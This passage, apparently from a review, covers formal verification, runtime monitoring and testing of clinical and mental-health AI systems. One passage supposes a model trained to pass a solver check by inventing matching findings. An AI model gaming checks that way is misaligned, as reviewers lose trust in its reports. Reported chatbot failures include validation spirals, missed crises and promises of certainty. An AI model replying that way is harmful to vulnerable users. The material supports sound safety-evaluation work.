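The solver receives facts from the report, not the image, so if a model reports a blunted angle on a normal X-ray and concludes that the patient has an effusion, the solver will classify the diagnosis as supported. Singh and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the model has described the image accurately and the report has been translated faithfully into facts. They leave checking the findings to the radiologist. Specialists in formal verification checked the translation of 100 examples and found no errors, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

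The opposite problem probably explains some of the lost recall. A model may identify pneumonia correctly from the image but describe it poorly, so the filter deletes a correct diagnosis. A model trained to pass the check could also learn to add a matching finding for every diagnosis, which would make its reports more consistent but no more accurate.

An error can enter at several points, and the solver removes only one kind:

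| Source of the error | Example | Does the solver remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The model reports blunting on a normal image | No |
| Extraction | "No blunting" becomes "blunting" | No |
| Knowledge base | The rules ignore old scarring, which can also blunt the angle | No, though it may expose rules that conflict |
| Reasoning | The facts and rules are right, but the model concludes pneumonia | Yes, relative to those facts and rules |

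Extraction errors can be hard to tell from reasoning errors afterwards. *SymDiag* (2026), which covers general rather than medical reasoning, translates each step of a model's reasoning into formulas in two ways. If an apparent mistake disappears under a slightly different translation that still fits the text, the system attributes the mistake to the translation.

### Giving a model and a program the same facts

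How much a solver can help depends on how many of a model's errors are reasoning errors. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, measured this by giving a language model and a program the same facts. The program follows a decision tree. They didn't use a solver because a tree of fixed conditions needs no search.

The task was to decide which of nine treatment scenarios in lung cancer guidelines applied to a patient. The order of the questions matters. For a patient whose cancer has spread to distant sites, the program first checks for a mutation that a targeted drug can treat, and then for progression after earlier treatment. Both the model and the program received the same structured record and the correct cancer stage. The figures below show how often each chose the reference scenario:

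| Method | All patients | No distant spread | Distant spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| Model with the guideline's rules | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| The same, with nine worked examples | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Program | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

The program's advantage came mostly from patients with distant spread. More elaborate prompting did not eliminate this advantage, and the worked examples made the model worse. But when the scenarios were grouped more coarsely, the model with step-by-step reasoning matched the program at 94.2%, so most of its mistakes came from confusing related scenarios.

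A keyword program produced the reference scenarios by sorting treatment plans written by the patients' own clinicians into the nine categories. Some of the remaining 20% may therefore be sorting errors or cases where a clinician had reason to depart from the guideline. Two coding assistants, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, coded the rules, and the researchers reviewed the code without independent clinical validation. The language models tested had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a large current model might make far fewer reasoning errors.

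Lu and colleagues then had the program work from facts that a language model had extracted. In the full system, the model fills in a structured record and a calculator works out the stage from the evidence. With these inputs, the program chose the reference scenario for 67.0% of patients, compared with 24.7% when it was given a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage. The program was the same in both cases, so the worse inputs lowered the rate by 42 percentage points, about twice what the program had gained over the best prompt.

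The whole system's accuracy depended on the task. On 7,458 cases built from guideline decision trees, its recommendations scored 96.3% for agreement with the reference, compared with 83.7% for the best alternative using the same model. On 7,747 multiple-choice questions, it led by less than half a percentage point, but it used less computation, making two model calls per question compared with about 21 for one system of cooperating agents. In one of six comparisons on the lung cancer cases, an earlier rule-based system produced better treatment plans.

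Another study shows which facts are hard to extract. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model answers a yes-or-no question at each step of a guideline, and a program counts the answers and chooses the branch. On 323 synthetic cases, the F1 score for choosing the exact pathway was 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.47 for headache. The prostate guideline relies on laboratory values, while the back pain guideline depends on how long symptoms have lasted and the headache guideline on what the patient does not have. The system never missed a patient who needed a referral, but this is weak evidence of safety because nearly all the cases needed one, including all 99 in the back pain set.

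### When the record does not say

Even a perfect extractor can't supply a fact that nobody wrote down. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. One test patient was a 65-year-old man with chest pain after orthopaedic surgery. The trial required a scan confirming a blood clot in the lung, but his record mentioned no such scan. A matcher based only on a language model classified him as ineligible. VERDICT classified him as eligible and listed 12 items to confirm at a visit. The answers differed because the two systems had different policies for missing information, and neither answer is a mistake in logic.

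VERDICT makes that policy explicit. Language models translate the trial's criteria into a formula and search the record for a value for each condition. If the record has no value, a written policy may supply one, such as "assume the patient does not take a drug that the record never mentions". Otherwise the condition remains unresolved. An SMT solver then checks whether the patient could meet all the criteria. The solver may give an unresolved condition any value that makes the patient eligible, and VERDICT lists that value as an assumption.

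A related search finds the fewest values that would have to change to reverse the decision. If a trial requires a kidney function of at least 60 and the patient's is 45, VERDICT would return "ineligible" and identify kidney function as the deciding condition.

The developers tested VERDICT on two sets of synthetic patients. On 552 patient-trial pairs, with GPT-4.1 as the language model, VERDICT had an F1 score of 0.900 and the best system without a solver had 0.884, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. On 363 other pairs, with GPT-5-mini, the scores were 0.828 and 0.776. A competing system that used a solver but had no explicit policy for missing information scored 0.700, so adding a solver was not enough to improve accuracy.

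With GPT-4.1, VERDICT had higher classifier precision than its closest competitor (92.7% against 85.0%) but lower recall (87.7% against 92.4%). With GPT-4o, it beat its closest competitor on both measures. The developers point out that low recall is a serious problem in trial matching, because nobody reviews the patients the system misses, while trial staff would probably catch a patient wrongly classified as eligible.

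They traced all 59 of VERDICT's errors on the 363 pairs and found that none came from the solver's reasoning. In 31, VERDICT's policy had filled in missing information differently from the reference. Another 14 arose because the human judges had assessed whether a trial was relevant rather than whether the patient strictly qualified. Translation errors caused 10, and the other four involved criteria that no record could settle or an incomplete trial description.

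GPT-5, a language model, labelled the 552 pairs by majority vote across five differently worded prompts. The prompts included explanations from the systems under comparison, which could have influenced the labels. One clinician checked 32 pairs, chosen to include many disputed ones, and at first disagreed with 15 of the labels. After reading GPT-5's reasoning, the clinician changed four of those verdicts, kept one and called the other ten ambiguous, mostly because it was unclear how to treat missing information.

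The clearest gain was in explanation. In 32 blind comparisons, a clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation 24 times and a competitor's three times, with five ties. The sample was small, and the clinicians who reviewed the system were co-authors of the paper. The developers also tested whether the reasons each system gave had determined its decision. They rewrote patients' records to remove the stated reason for exclusion and ran the system again. VERDICT changed its decision in 84.3% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the best system without a solver. However, a clinician found only 7 of 15 rewritten records for VERDICT valid. After a correction for such errors, the estimates were 80.9% for VERDICT and 72.7% for the other system, with wide, overlapping margins.

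### Keeping "unknown" as an answer

Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) treat uncertain facts differently in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*. In their system, VerClin, a condition can be established, contradicted, both (when the evidence conflicts) or unknown.

Their example is a 52-year-old man with chest tightness on exertion and a normal first troponin, a blood test for heart damage. He also has a sore calf and has just taken a 13-hour flight. A model that focuses on the most likely explanation may tell him he can go home. The normal test makes a heart attack less likely, but it doesn't contradict the flight or the sore calf, so the guidance on blood clots still applies.

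A fixed program matches the facts of a case to guidelines. If an unknown condition could change the result, a language model judges it from the evidence and the program runs again. A proven exclusion always overrides a match. Other models then review each matched guideline from the viewpoint of a medical specialty, and VerClin drops it if all of them reject it. The remaining guidelines go to GPT-5.2 in an order set by

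position = 1 + priority rank + match rank

where priority runs from 0 (critical) to 3 (low) and match from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak). A critical guideline with a weak match has position 3, ahead of a low-priority guideline with a strong match at position 4. GPT-5.2 then writes the answer, and no program checks whether it follows the guidance. VerClin therefore gives no guarantee about its final output.

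| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 alone (high reasoning) | GPT-5.2 with five retrieved guidelines | VerClin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 40.4 | 45.7 | 50.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | 46.9 | 69.9 | 74.4 |
| LLMEval-Med (reasoning and safety) | 85.3 | 90.5 | 90.5 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because GPT-5.2 on its own had no access to the guidelines, which Fan and colleagues drew from the benchmarks' material, including scoring rubrics. On HealthBench Hard, the answers improved most in completeness but followed the user's instructions slightly less well. VerClin's developers also corrected its rules using failures on the same benchmarks, so the scores probably overstate how well it would do on new cases. No clinicians independently judged the answers.

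The system depended heavily on the language model's judgment of unknown conditions. Without it, the score on HealthBench Professional fell by 8.7 points because many guidelines remained unresolved. Removing part of the typed representation of medical facts raised the score by 0.5 points, so more formal structure does not always improve the quality of written answers.

### Which decisions to leave to rules

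Rules are a good replacement for a model's reasoning when a guideline already sets out the procedure and each condition is a checkable fact, such as a laboratory value, a cancer stage or a previous treatment. The same facts then always lead to the same decision, and a clinician who disagrees can find the rule that produced the decision. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that rules help most when the order of several conditions matters.

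A program does worse when a patient doesn't fit the categories its developers planned for. The last rule in the lung cancer program places every remaining patient without distant spread in the "resectable" scenario, for tumours that a surgeon can remove. That would include a patient with a small tumour who is too frail for an operation. The stage calculator also ignores uncertain descriptions of distant disease, so it would treat a lesion "suspicious for metastasis" as no spread. A language model that read the whole note might notice either problem. To make use of this, the developer has to let the program return "none of these" and pass the case to the model or, preferably, to a clinician.

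Not every missing fact has to be resolved. If a patient's kidney function already rules him out of a trial, it makes no difference whether he takes a drug that the record doesn't mention. A solver can identify such cases by checking whether the decision is the same for every possible value of the missing fact. Someone has to look for the fact, ask the patient or apply a policy only if the decision changes.

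How a system treats missing information is partly a value judgment. VERDICT's developers warn that a system that counts missing information against patients will exclude more of those with thin records, who often have less continuous care or poorer insurance. They also warn that a solver's trace can make reviewers less careful, because it looks like a proof of the whole decision even though it starts from facts that a language model extracted. They recommend that the interface show those facts and their source text at least as prominently as the solver's result.

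## Can safety be verified over a whole conversation?

The safeguard that Lyu and colleagues built reads one exchange at a time. Testers of mental-health chatbots usually do the same, sending a worrying message and grading the reply. A chatbot can do well on such a test and still respond badly as a conversation continues, so some researchers specify and check its behavior over many turns.

### Chatbots that pass a short test and fail a long one

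*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three small open-source mental-health chatbots with direct prompts and in long conversations. In response to 50 prompts that raised suicide directly, the chatbots gave suitable crisis resources 92%, 88% and 85% of the time. In the long conversations, the language model Llama-3-8B played patients whose distress and trust rose or fell with each reply. A search program picked the patient's next move from six options, such as seeking validation or revealing a crisis, and favoured paths that had already led to failures. Another language model labelled the failures.

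The search found 67 distinct ways for a conversation to go wrong. In 15 of them the chatbot missed a growing crisis, and all three chatbots did this when the patient disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly. The most common failure, accounting for 19 of the 67, was the "validation spiral", in which the chatbot keeps telling the patient that their feelings are understandable, without suggesting another way to see things or to cope, and the patient becomes more hopeless. Three mental-health practitioners read 12 of the transcripts, and all three found the validation spirals concerning.

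These counts do not measure how often real users meet such failures, because the program was searching for them. A random search with the same computing budget found only 29 failures. The labels are also imperfect. On conversation segments that people had labelled, 82% of the model's crisis flags were correct, so perhaps three of the 15 crisis failures were flagged by mistake.

Another weakness of the comparison with the short test is that the short prompts were direct while the disclosures in the long conversations were indirect, so the chatbots might also have failed on a single indirect message. In the published example of a validation spiral, the patient says by the fifth turn that everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot offers sympathy but no crisis number. Checking that reply alone could have caught the failure.

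*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3, three general-purpose models, under gradual pressure. GPT-5.2 played 50 invented patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. In one condition the patient followed a slowly escalating script, and in the other the patient adapted to any weakness in the model's previous reply. After each reply, GPT-5.2 also judged whether the model had crossed a boundary listed in the patient's profile.

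| | Scripted patient | Adaptive patient |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a breach | 87.3% | 88% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 9.21 | 4.64 |
| Breaches that were promises of certainty | 56.5% | 48.5% |

A typical promise of certainty is "You will definitely be fine". Cheng and colleagues argue that such promises can harm people with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, because repeated reassurance briefly relieves their anxiety but makes uncertainty harder to tolerate. Language that permitted or encouraged self-harm was much rarer than promises of certainty.

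GPT-5.2 wrote the profiles, played the patients and judged the replies, so any bias it has could affect every stage. The researchers reviewed the logs for a random sample of 20 patients by hand. The simulated patients were trying to push the models over a boundary, and Cheng and colleagues say the rates do not estimate risk for real people.

Both studies are good evidence against *testing* a chatbot with single messages, but weaker evidence against *checking* its replies one at a time. A program that detects "You will definitely be fine" can do so as easily on turn nine as on turn one. A rule covering several turns is necessary when replies are acceptable individually but not together, or when a reply is acceptable only after certain earlier events.

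### A rule about what has happened so far

Saying goodbye is usually harmless, but it can be harmful immediately after someone has disclosed a plan to kill themselves. Suppose a clinic requires that every crisis disclosure be answered before the session closes. Past-time temporal logic can state this rule using only the conversation up to the current turn.

A model or program first labels each turn with yes-or-no facts, called propositions. This rule needs three: *crisis* (the user discloses a crisis), *resource* (the chatbot gives a crisis resource) and *close* (the session ends). The resulting list of labelled turns is called a trace. The logic then adds operators that refer to earlier turns:

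| Operator | When it is true at the current turn |
|---|---|
| previous *p* | *p* was true one turn ago |
| once *p* | *p* is true now or was true at some earlier turn |
| *p* S *q* | *q* is true now or was true at some earlier turn, and *p* has been true at every turn after it |

The S stands for "since". With □ for "at every turn" and ¬ for "not", the clinic's rule is

□(close → ¬(¬resource S crisis))

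The inner part, ¬resource S crisis, is true if the user has disclosed a crisis and the chatbot has given no resource since. The whole formula therefore forbids closing the session while a disclosure is unanswered.

A program can check the rule without rereading the conversation. It stores one yes-or-no value, *u*, for "a disclosure is unanswered". Before the first turn *u* is false, and after each turn the program updates it:

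new *u* = crisis, or (old *u* and not resource)

Here is the calculation for a conversation of four turns, counting each message as one turn:

| Turn | What happens | crisis | resource | close | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user reveals that they have been saving up tablets | yes | no | no | true |
| 2 | The chatbot gives the number 988 | no | yes | no | false |
| 3 | The user refuses to call and writes that this is their last night | yes | no | no | true |
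| 4 | The chatbot wishes them good night and ends the session | no | no | yes | true |

The session closes at turn 4 while *u* is true, so the conversation violates the rule. The number at turn 2 does not satisfy it, because the second disclosure came later.

If the labelling model interprets "this is my last night" as referring to the end of a holiday and labels turn 3 "no crisis", *u* stays false at turns 3 and 4. The program then reports no violation, although it would have reported one if the label had been correct.

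The fact-extraction errors that affect single replies also affect whole conversations, where they last longer and have more chances to occur. A false "crisis" label keeps *u* true until the chatbot next gives a resource. If a model wrongly labels 2% of harmless messages as crises, and the errors are independent, a harmless conversation with 20 user messages has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false label.

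The result also depends on how the developer divides the conversation into turns. If one turn contained both a message and its reply, a resource in the reply would be in the same turn as the disclosure. The operator S covers only *later* turns, so the program would wrongly treat the disclosure as unanswered.

The rule also allows some bad conversations. The chatbot could wait 50 turns before giving a number, or the user could simply stop typing, in which case the session may not close for hours. A stricter rule requires the very next message to contain a resource:

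□¬(*u* and previous *u*)

This assumes that the user and the chatbot take turns. Someone who sends two alarming messages in a row would trigger a violation before the chatbot could reply.

Temporal logic can describe a validation spiral too. Chandra and colleagues recommend that a chatbot suggest a coping strategy or another way of seeing things after a set number of purely validating replies. For a trace that contains only the chatbot's replies, with *v* for "validates and does nothing else" and a limit of two in a row, the rule is

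□¬(*v* and previous *v* and previous previous *v*)

Three methods can check rules about a conversation, and their results concern different things:

| Method | What it examines | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitoring | The labelled turns of a real conversation | That conversation up to the current turn |
| Model checking | Every path through a finite model of the dialogue | All conversations that the model describes |
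| Statistical model checking | Random simulations of a model, such as one fitted to past sessions | The estimated probability of an outcome in that model |

### Monitoring a real conversation

TemporalGuard (Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled, 2026) is a runtime monitor for conversations with language models. According to *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), it translates messages into propositions and checks the resulting trace against past-time rules. It treats the conversation much as other monitors treat the log of a running program, so it needs no access to the model's weights.

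Writing the formulas takes some skill. Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, had a language model translate English requirements into past-time formulas and then write the monitors. Some of their prompts made the model check its own output. A plausible translation can still be wrong in a way that only certain conversations reveal. For the clinic's rule, a model might write

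□(close → (once crisis → once resource))

This formula accepts the four-turn conversation, because the chatbot did give a number once, before the second disclosure.

Earlier monitors worked with chatbots that already produced formal labels. *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) monitors chatbots that sort each message into one of a fixed list of intents and choose a response that a developer has designed. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps a user lay out a virtual factory floor, and one rule forbids placing a robot where another object already stands.

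Their program sends the monitor the recognised intent and, later, the action the chatbot is about to take. If either breaks a rule, the chatbot takes no action, explains the problem and waits for the next message. Gatti and colleagues built versions for two common chatbot platforms, Rasa and Dialogflow. Both versions check whether the messages are consistent with one another, not whether the classifier has understood each one. The researchers leave chatbots that generate their own text to future work.

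A monitor receives only the conversation so far, so it often cannot give a final verdict. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, therefore use three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. While a conversation continues, the clinic's rule can become false but never true, since the next turn might break it. A rule that every disclosure must *eventually* receive a resource is even less useful during a conversation, because the resource might still come and so the rule can't become false.

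The trace also has to contain every relevant event. If a nurse phones the user after turn 3 and records the call in a different system, the chatbot's monitor will still treat the disclosure as unanswered. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty for groups of language-model agents, which have no single shared log. Each agent checks past-time conditions over the events visible to it, including those it can learn about through messages from other agents. The paper proves that its monitor evaluates these conditions correctly, and the theorem prover Lean has checked the proof.

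### Why a monitor cannot take back a reply

In the four-turn conversation, the monitor detects the violation at turn 4. If it checks messages only after the chatbot sends them, the user has already seen the goodbye. Sending the 988 number an hour later might help the person, but it would not change the verdict, because □ covers every turn and the session closed with a disclosure unanswered.

To prevent the violation, the monitor has to check the draft before the user sees it. The program can then replace the goodbye with a message that gives a crisis number. Gatti and colleagues' design also checks actions in advance, and Kamath and colleagues check an agent's tool calls while the model is still generating them. Many chatbots, however, display words as the model produces them. Their developers have to either delay the text until the check is finished or accept that the user may read part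 of a reply that the monitor then rejects.

A program can hold back only its own actions, so no monitor can stop a user from closing the app just after turn 3. A rule that applies only when the session closes therefore takes effect too late. The stricter rule, which requires a resource in the next message, lets the program act while the user may still be reading.

Some monitors try to predict violations. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes one called Pro2Guard, which models an agent's behaviour as a set of states with probabilities for moving between them. It uses this model to estimate the chance of an unsafe outcome. Ferrando proposes that language models could also suggest how an observed sequence of events is likely to continue. If a prediction proved unreliable, the system would ignore it and return to ordinary monitoring. The proposal has not been tested in experiments,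 and Ferrando notes that a language model may be too slow for some real-time uses. A program that acted on predictions would also interrupt some conversations that would have gone well.

### Why plain past-time logic cannot limit the false-alarm rate

A clinic might also want to limit unnecessary interruptions, such as "at most 5 of the last 100 flags were false alarms". Kekatos and colleagues point out that plain past-time logic cannot state such a limit directly because it has no arithmetic. Its formulas combine only true and false values.

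A developer can avoid counting when the numbers are small. "At most one of the last three flags was false" means that no two of the three were false, so the formula has only three pairs to rule out. For "at most 5 of the last 100", a formula built this way would have to rule out all 1,192,052,400 sets of six flags. A cleverer encoding can be much shorter, because the window has a finite number of cases. But no past-time formula can limit the share of false alarms over a whole history of any length, because the formula's monitor stores a fixed number of yes-or-no values and the count can grow without limit.

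Kekatos and colleagues recommend richer languages for these rules, such as metric first-order temporal logic with aggregation, which can measure time, refer to individual objects and compute totals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses this family of logics for rules such as "an irreversible action on an object requires an earlier approval for the same object". A hospital could write a similar rule for each patient, so that approval to change one patient's record would not count for another's. The cumulative risk scores that Chandra and colleagues recommend would also need a language that supports arithmetic.

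Even a monitor that can do arithmetic needs data on which flags were false. The chatbot's log records each flag, but not whether the person was at risk. Someone has to review the flagged conversations and add their judgments to the trace, and those judgments will sometimes be wrong or disputed.

### Checking every path through a model of the dialogue

Model checking can find faults in a chatbot's design before anyone uses it. Gatti and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers used UPPAAL, the model checker from the infusion-pump study, to verify the conversation flow of a hotel-booking chatbot. They collected feedback from developers and judged the method reasonably easy to learn.

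A developer can model a mental-health dialogue in the same way. Suppose the session is in a state called "alert" when a disclosure is unanswered, and in a state called "talk" otherwise. A disclosure moves the session from "talk" to "alert", and providing a crisis resource moves it back. The chatbot may say goodbye only in "talk". The developer then adds a commercial rule that closes the session when a free user reaches the daily message limit.

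The model checker would find that this limit also applies in "alert". Its counterexample would be a conversation in which a user discloses a crisis in their last permitted message and gets no reply before the session closes. The developer could fix the fault by having the program send a crisis number before it enforces the limit. The checker could then prove the rule for conversations of any length.

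The proof, however, assumes that the software recognises every disclosure. To drop that assumption, the developer can add a state called "missed", in which the user has disclosed a crisis but the software behaves as if it were in "talk". The model checker then finds a path from "missed" to a goodbye. No rule that relies on the crisis label can remove this path, because the software cannot distinguish "missed" from "talk".

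The developer could have the program give a crisis number before closing any conversation. The clinic's rule would then hold whatever the classifier did, but people who don't need the number would see it too, as they would with a tool that adds 988 to every reply. The number might also come long after the disclosure, so the program would still need the classifier to respond promptly.

How closely the formal model matches the chatbot depends on the chatbot's design. In the catheter-care chatbot, state machines run part of the conversation, so a model of those machines is close to the program itself. If a language model writes freely, a finite model describes only what the developer expects the chatbot to do. A language-model agent that writes out a plan before acting is easier to check, because the program can examine the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a system that extracts requirements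 from a user's request, writes them in temporal logic and verifies that the agent's plan meets them. A chatbot cannot plan a supportive conversation this way, because the conversation also depends on what the user says.

### Estimating probabilities from past therapy sessions

The model checker classes a missed disclosure as either possible or impossible. A stochastic model instead gives each step a probability. Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Do You Understand How I Feel?* to study empathy in therapy sessions, as an early step towards verified therapy chatbots.

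They used stochastic hybrid automata, which are state machines with random transitions and quantities that change continuously. One automaton represents the therapist and another the patient. Each state is a phase of the conversation, and each speaker moves between phases by performing a dialogue act, such as asking a question or giving information. A continuous variable represents the patient's valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant their emotional state is.

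The probabilities come from MEMO, a collection of counselling and therapy conversations with labels for phases and dialogue acts. If therapists in one phase asked a question in 30 of 100 cases, the model would give that act a probability of 0.3. MEMO has no labels for valence, so Dettori and colleagues estimated it with a model trained on IEMOCAP, a set of recordings made for research on recognising emotions. They also took turn lengths from IEMOCAP. They compared the automata with MEMO conversations set aside for testing and judged that the model reproduced the main patterns well.

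Statistical model checking then estimates how often the model meets a requirement. The program simulates many random sessions, checks the requirement in each one and calculates an interval for the probability. For example, if 75 of 100 sessions met the requirement, a 95% interval would run from about 65% to 83%.

Dettori and colleagues tested three ways for the therapist to choose the next dialogue act. The "random" strategy picks any act, the "data-driven" strategy copies the frequencies in the training conversations, and the "high valence" strategy picks the act that most improves the patient's modelled valence. The estimated probabilities, rounded to whole percentages, were:

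| Requirement, within a time limit | High valence | Random | Data-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The therapist uses sympathetic reasoning | 74–84% | 67–77% | 67–77% |
| The session ends with valence above a threshold | 20–29% | 17–26% | 10–19% |
| A positive state lasts for a set time | 94–100% | 86–95% | 91–99% |

The high-valence strategy had the highest estimate for all three requirements, but its interval overlaps the other strategy's in every comparison except the one with the data-driven strategy on how sessions end. The overlap leaves most of these advantages uncertain, though it does not prove that the strategies are equally good. Simulating more sessions would easily narrow the intervals. This would reduce uncertainty about what the model does, but would add no information about patients.

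The result also follows partly from the setup, because the high-valence strategy maximises modelled valence and two of the three requirements measure it. The data-driven strategy, which imitates real counsellors, did about as well as choosing at random. Dettori and colleagues suggest that counsellors may have aims besides improving the patient's mood at each step. A counsellor who helps someone talk about a bereavement may make them feel worse for a while, and under this model that would count against the counsellor.

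One formula is looser than the requirement it represents. The third requirement is that a positive state lasts for a set time, but the formula only requires valence to be above the threshold at some moment when a clock has reached that time. Elsewhere in the paper, the clock measures how long the current phase has lasted. If it does so here, the formula could be satisfied even if valence was low for almost the whole phase and rose just before the check.

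The strategies also specify only the type of act, such as asking a question, and not the wording. The model would therefore treat "What has helped you before?" and "Why can't you just cope?" alike. Dettori and colleagues plan to add a component that suggests replies based on the chosen strategy. Until someone compares the resulting conversations with the model, its probabilities describe simulated sessions, not a chatbot's behaviour.

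## What can testing establish about missed crises and false alarms?

A rule such as "never close the session while a disclosure is unanswered" works only if the software recognises disclosures, and nobody can prove this from a classifier's code. The correct label is a human judgment, which the code doesn't contain. If a clinic decides that self-injury without suicidal intent counts as a crisis, the classifier's accuracy changes even though its code stays the same. Accuracy also depends on which messages people will send, which nobody knows in advance. A developer can therefore only estimate accuracy, by testing the classifier on a sample of messages that clinicians have labelled.

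### Why most flags can be wrong

Sensitivity is the share of crisis messages that a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of non-crisis messages that it leaves unflagged. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on both and on prevalence, the share of all messages that are crises.

Suppose 1% of messages are crises, and sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. Out of 10,000 messages, the classifier would produce:

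| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, so classifier precision is about 16%. With *p* for prevalence, the general formula is

precision = sensitivity · *p* / (sensitivity · *p* + (1 − specificity) · (1 − *p*))

The same classifier would have a precision of 83% on a crisis line where 20% of messages are crises, and 95% on a test set that is half crises. A developer who tests on a balanced set and then installs the classifier in a general wellness app will therefore get far more false alarms per correct flag than in the test. At 1% prevalence, specificity would have to rise to about 99% for half the flags to be correct.

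Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. This classifier labels 95% of the messages correctly, while a program that never flags anything would label 99% correctly but miss every crisis. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't report sensitivity and specificity at clinically meaningful thresholds.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which that score triggers a flag. A lower threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms. Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after a flag. Showing 495 people a phone number they don't need takes little effort, but a nurse would need many hours to ring each of them.

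### How many crises does a test need?

Suppose a developer wants to show that the miss rate is below 0.1%. If it were exactly 0.1%, the chance of testing *n* independent crisis messages without a miss would be 0.999^*n*. This falls to 5% at

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If a classifier misses none of about 3,000 crisis messages, the test shows with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 0.1%. If it misses one, the test needs about 4,700 messages in total to support the same conclusion.

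At 1% prevalence, a random sample needs about 300,000 messages to include 3,000 crises. Clinicians would have to read all of them, because the misses are among the messages that the classifier did not flag. Writing crisis messages or collecting them from forums takes much less work, but then the result applies only to messages of that kind.

The messages also have to be independent. If 3,000 messages come from 50 people, and the classifier misclassifies one person's slang, many misses could have a single cause. Repeating a test doesn't solve this. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, describes a study that sent 30 queries 100 times each to each of three chatbots, collecting 9,000 replies. The repetitions help measure how much the replies vary, but the study still covers only 30 queries.

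Real tests are often tiny. The rule-based safeguard built by Lyu and colleagues missed 2 of 13 violations of the crisis rule, or 15%. The textbook formula for a 95% interval gives −4% to 35%, which is no use because a miss rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. It contains every miss rate *p* that satisfies

|2/13 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/13)

which gives about 4% to 42%. A safeguard that misses one violation in 25 and one that misses two in five are both compatible with this result. If there had been 20 misses in 130, the interval would be 10% to 23%. It allows only for chance in the choice of messages, so it doesn't get wider if the labels are wrong or the messages are unlike those of real users.

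### Recent tests of crisis detection

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tests a crisis classifier on 40 Reddit posts, ten in each of four categories, one of which is "no crisis". For that category, it reports a recall (the share of such posts labelled correctly) of 1.00 and a precision of 0.77. The recall means that the classifier flagged none of the ten harmless posts. The precision means that it labelled 13 posts "no crisis", so three of them must have been crises. It therefore missed 3 of the 30 crisis posts, a miss rate with a Wilson interval of about 3% to 26%. These results imply the opposite of the paper's interpretation, which is that the classifier has a slight tendency to flag harmless posts, a bias the paper calls desirable.

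The same model can perform very differently on different tests. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* reports a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91% for models such as GPT-4o mini on synthetic journal entries. If 1% of entries showed suicide risk, about one flag in ten would be correct. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), a benchmark for chatbots that support caregivers, GPT-4o mini detected only 11.8% of crisis signals. The tasks probably explain part of the difference, since screening a journal entry for risk is easier than noticing a hint while answering a question about something else.

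The best of the four models in *InvisibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, detected 58.3% of explicit crisis signals, such as "I want to die", and 31.2% of masked ones, such as a mention of stockpiling pills. Its overall figure of 44.8% is the plain average of the two, so a different mix of signals would give a different result. The benchmark has only 17 scenarios, and a language model judged the replies under a scheme that the paper calls provisional. *InvisibleBench* concludes that chatbots need deterministic crisis routing, but such routing would still need a way to recognise masked signals, which the models missed more often than explicit ones.

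Testing on clear cases can also make a classifier look better than it is. Across the review's four studies of risk assessment, chatbots agreed reasonably well with clinical benchmarks when risk was very high or very low, but failed at the levels in between. One study found that the most acute cases were rated too low and the least acute too high.

Larger test sets are becoming available. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) collects more than 2,000 user inputs from 12 public datasets and sorts them into six types of crisis, and *CRADLE Bench* (2025) is a benchmark labelled by clinicians. Neither can replace data from chatbots in use. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, research on real-time detection in deployed consumer chatbots is "virtually nonexistent", so nobody outside the companies knows how many suicidal young people these chatbots recognise.

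### Simulated users and model judges

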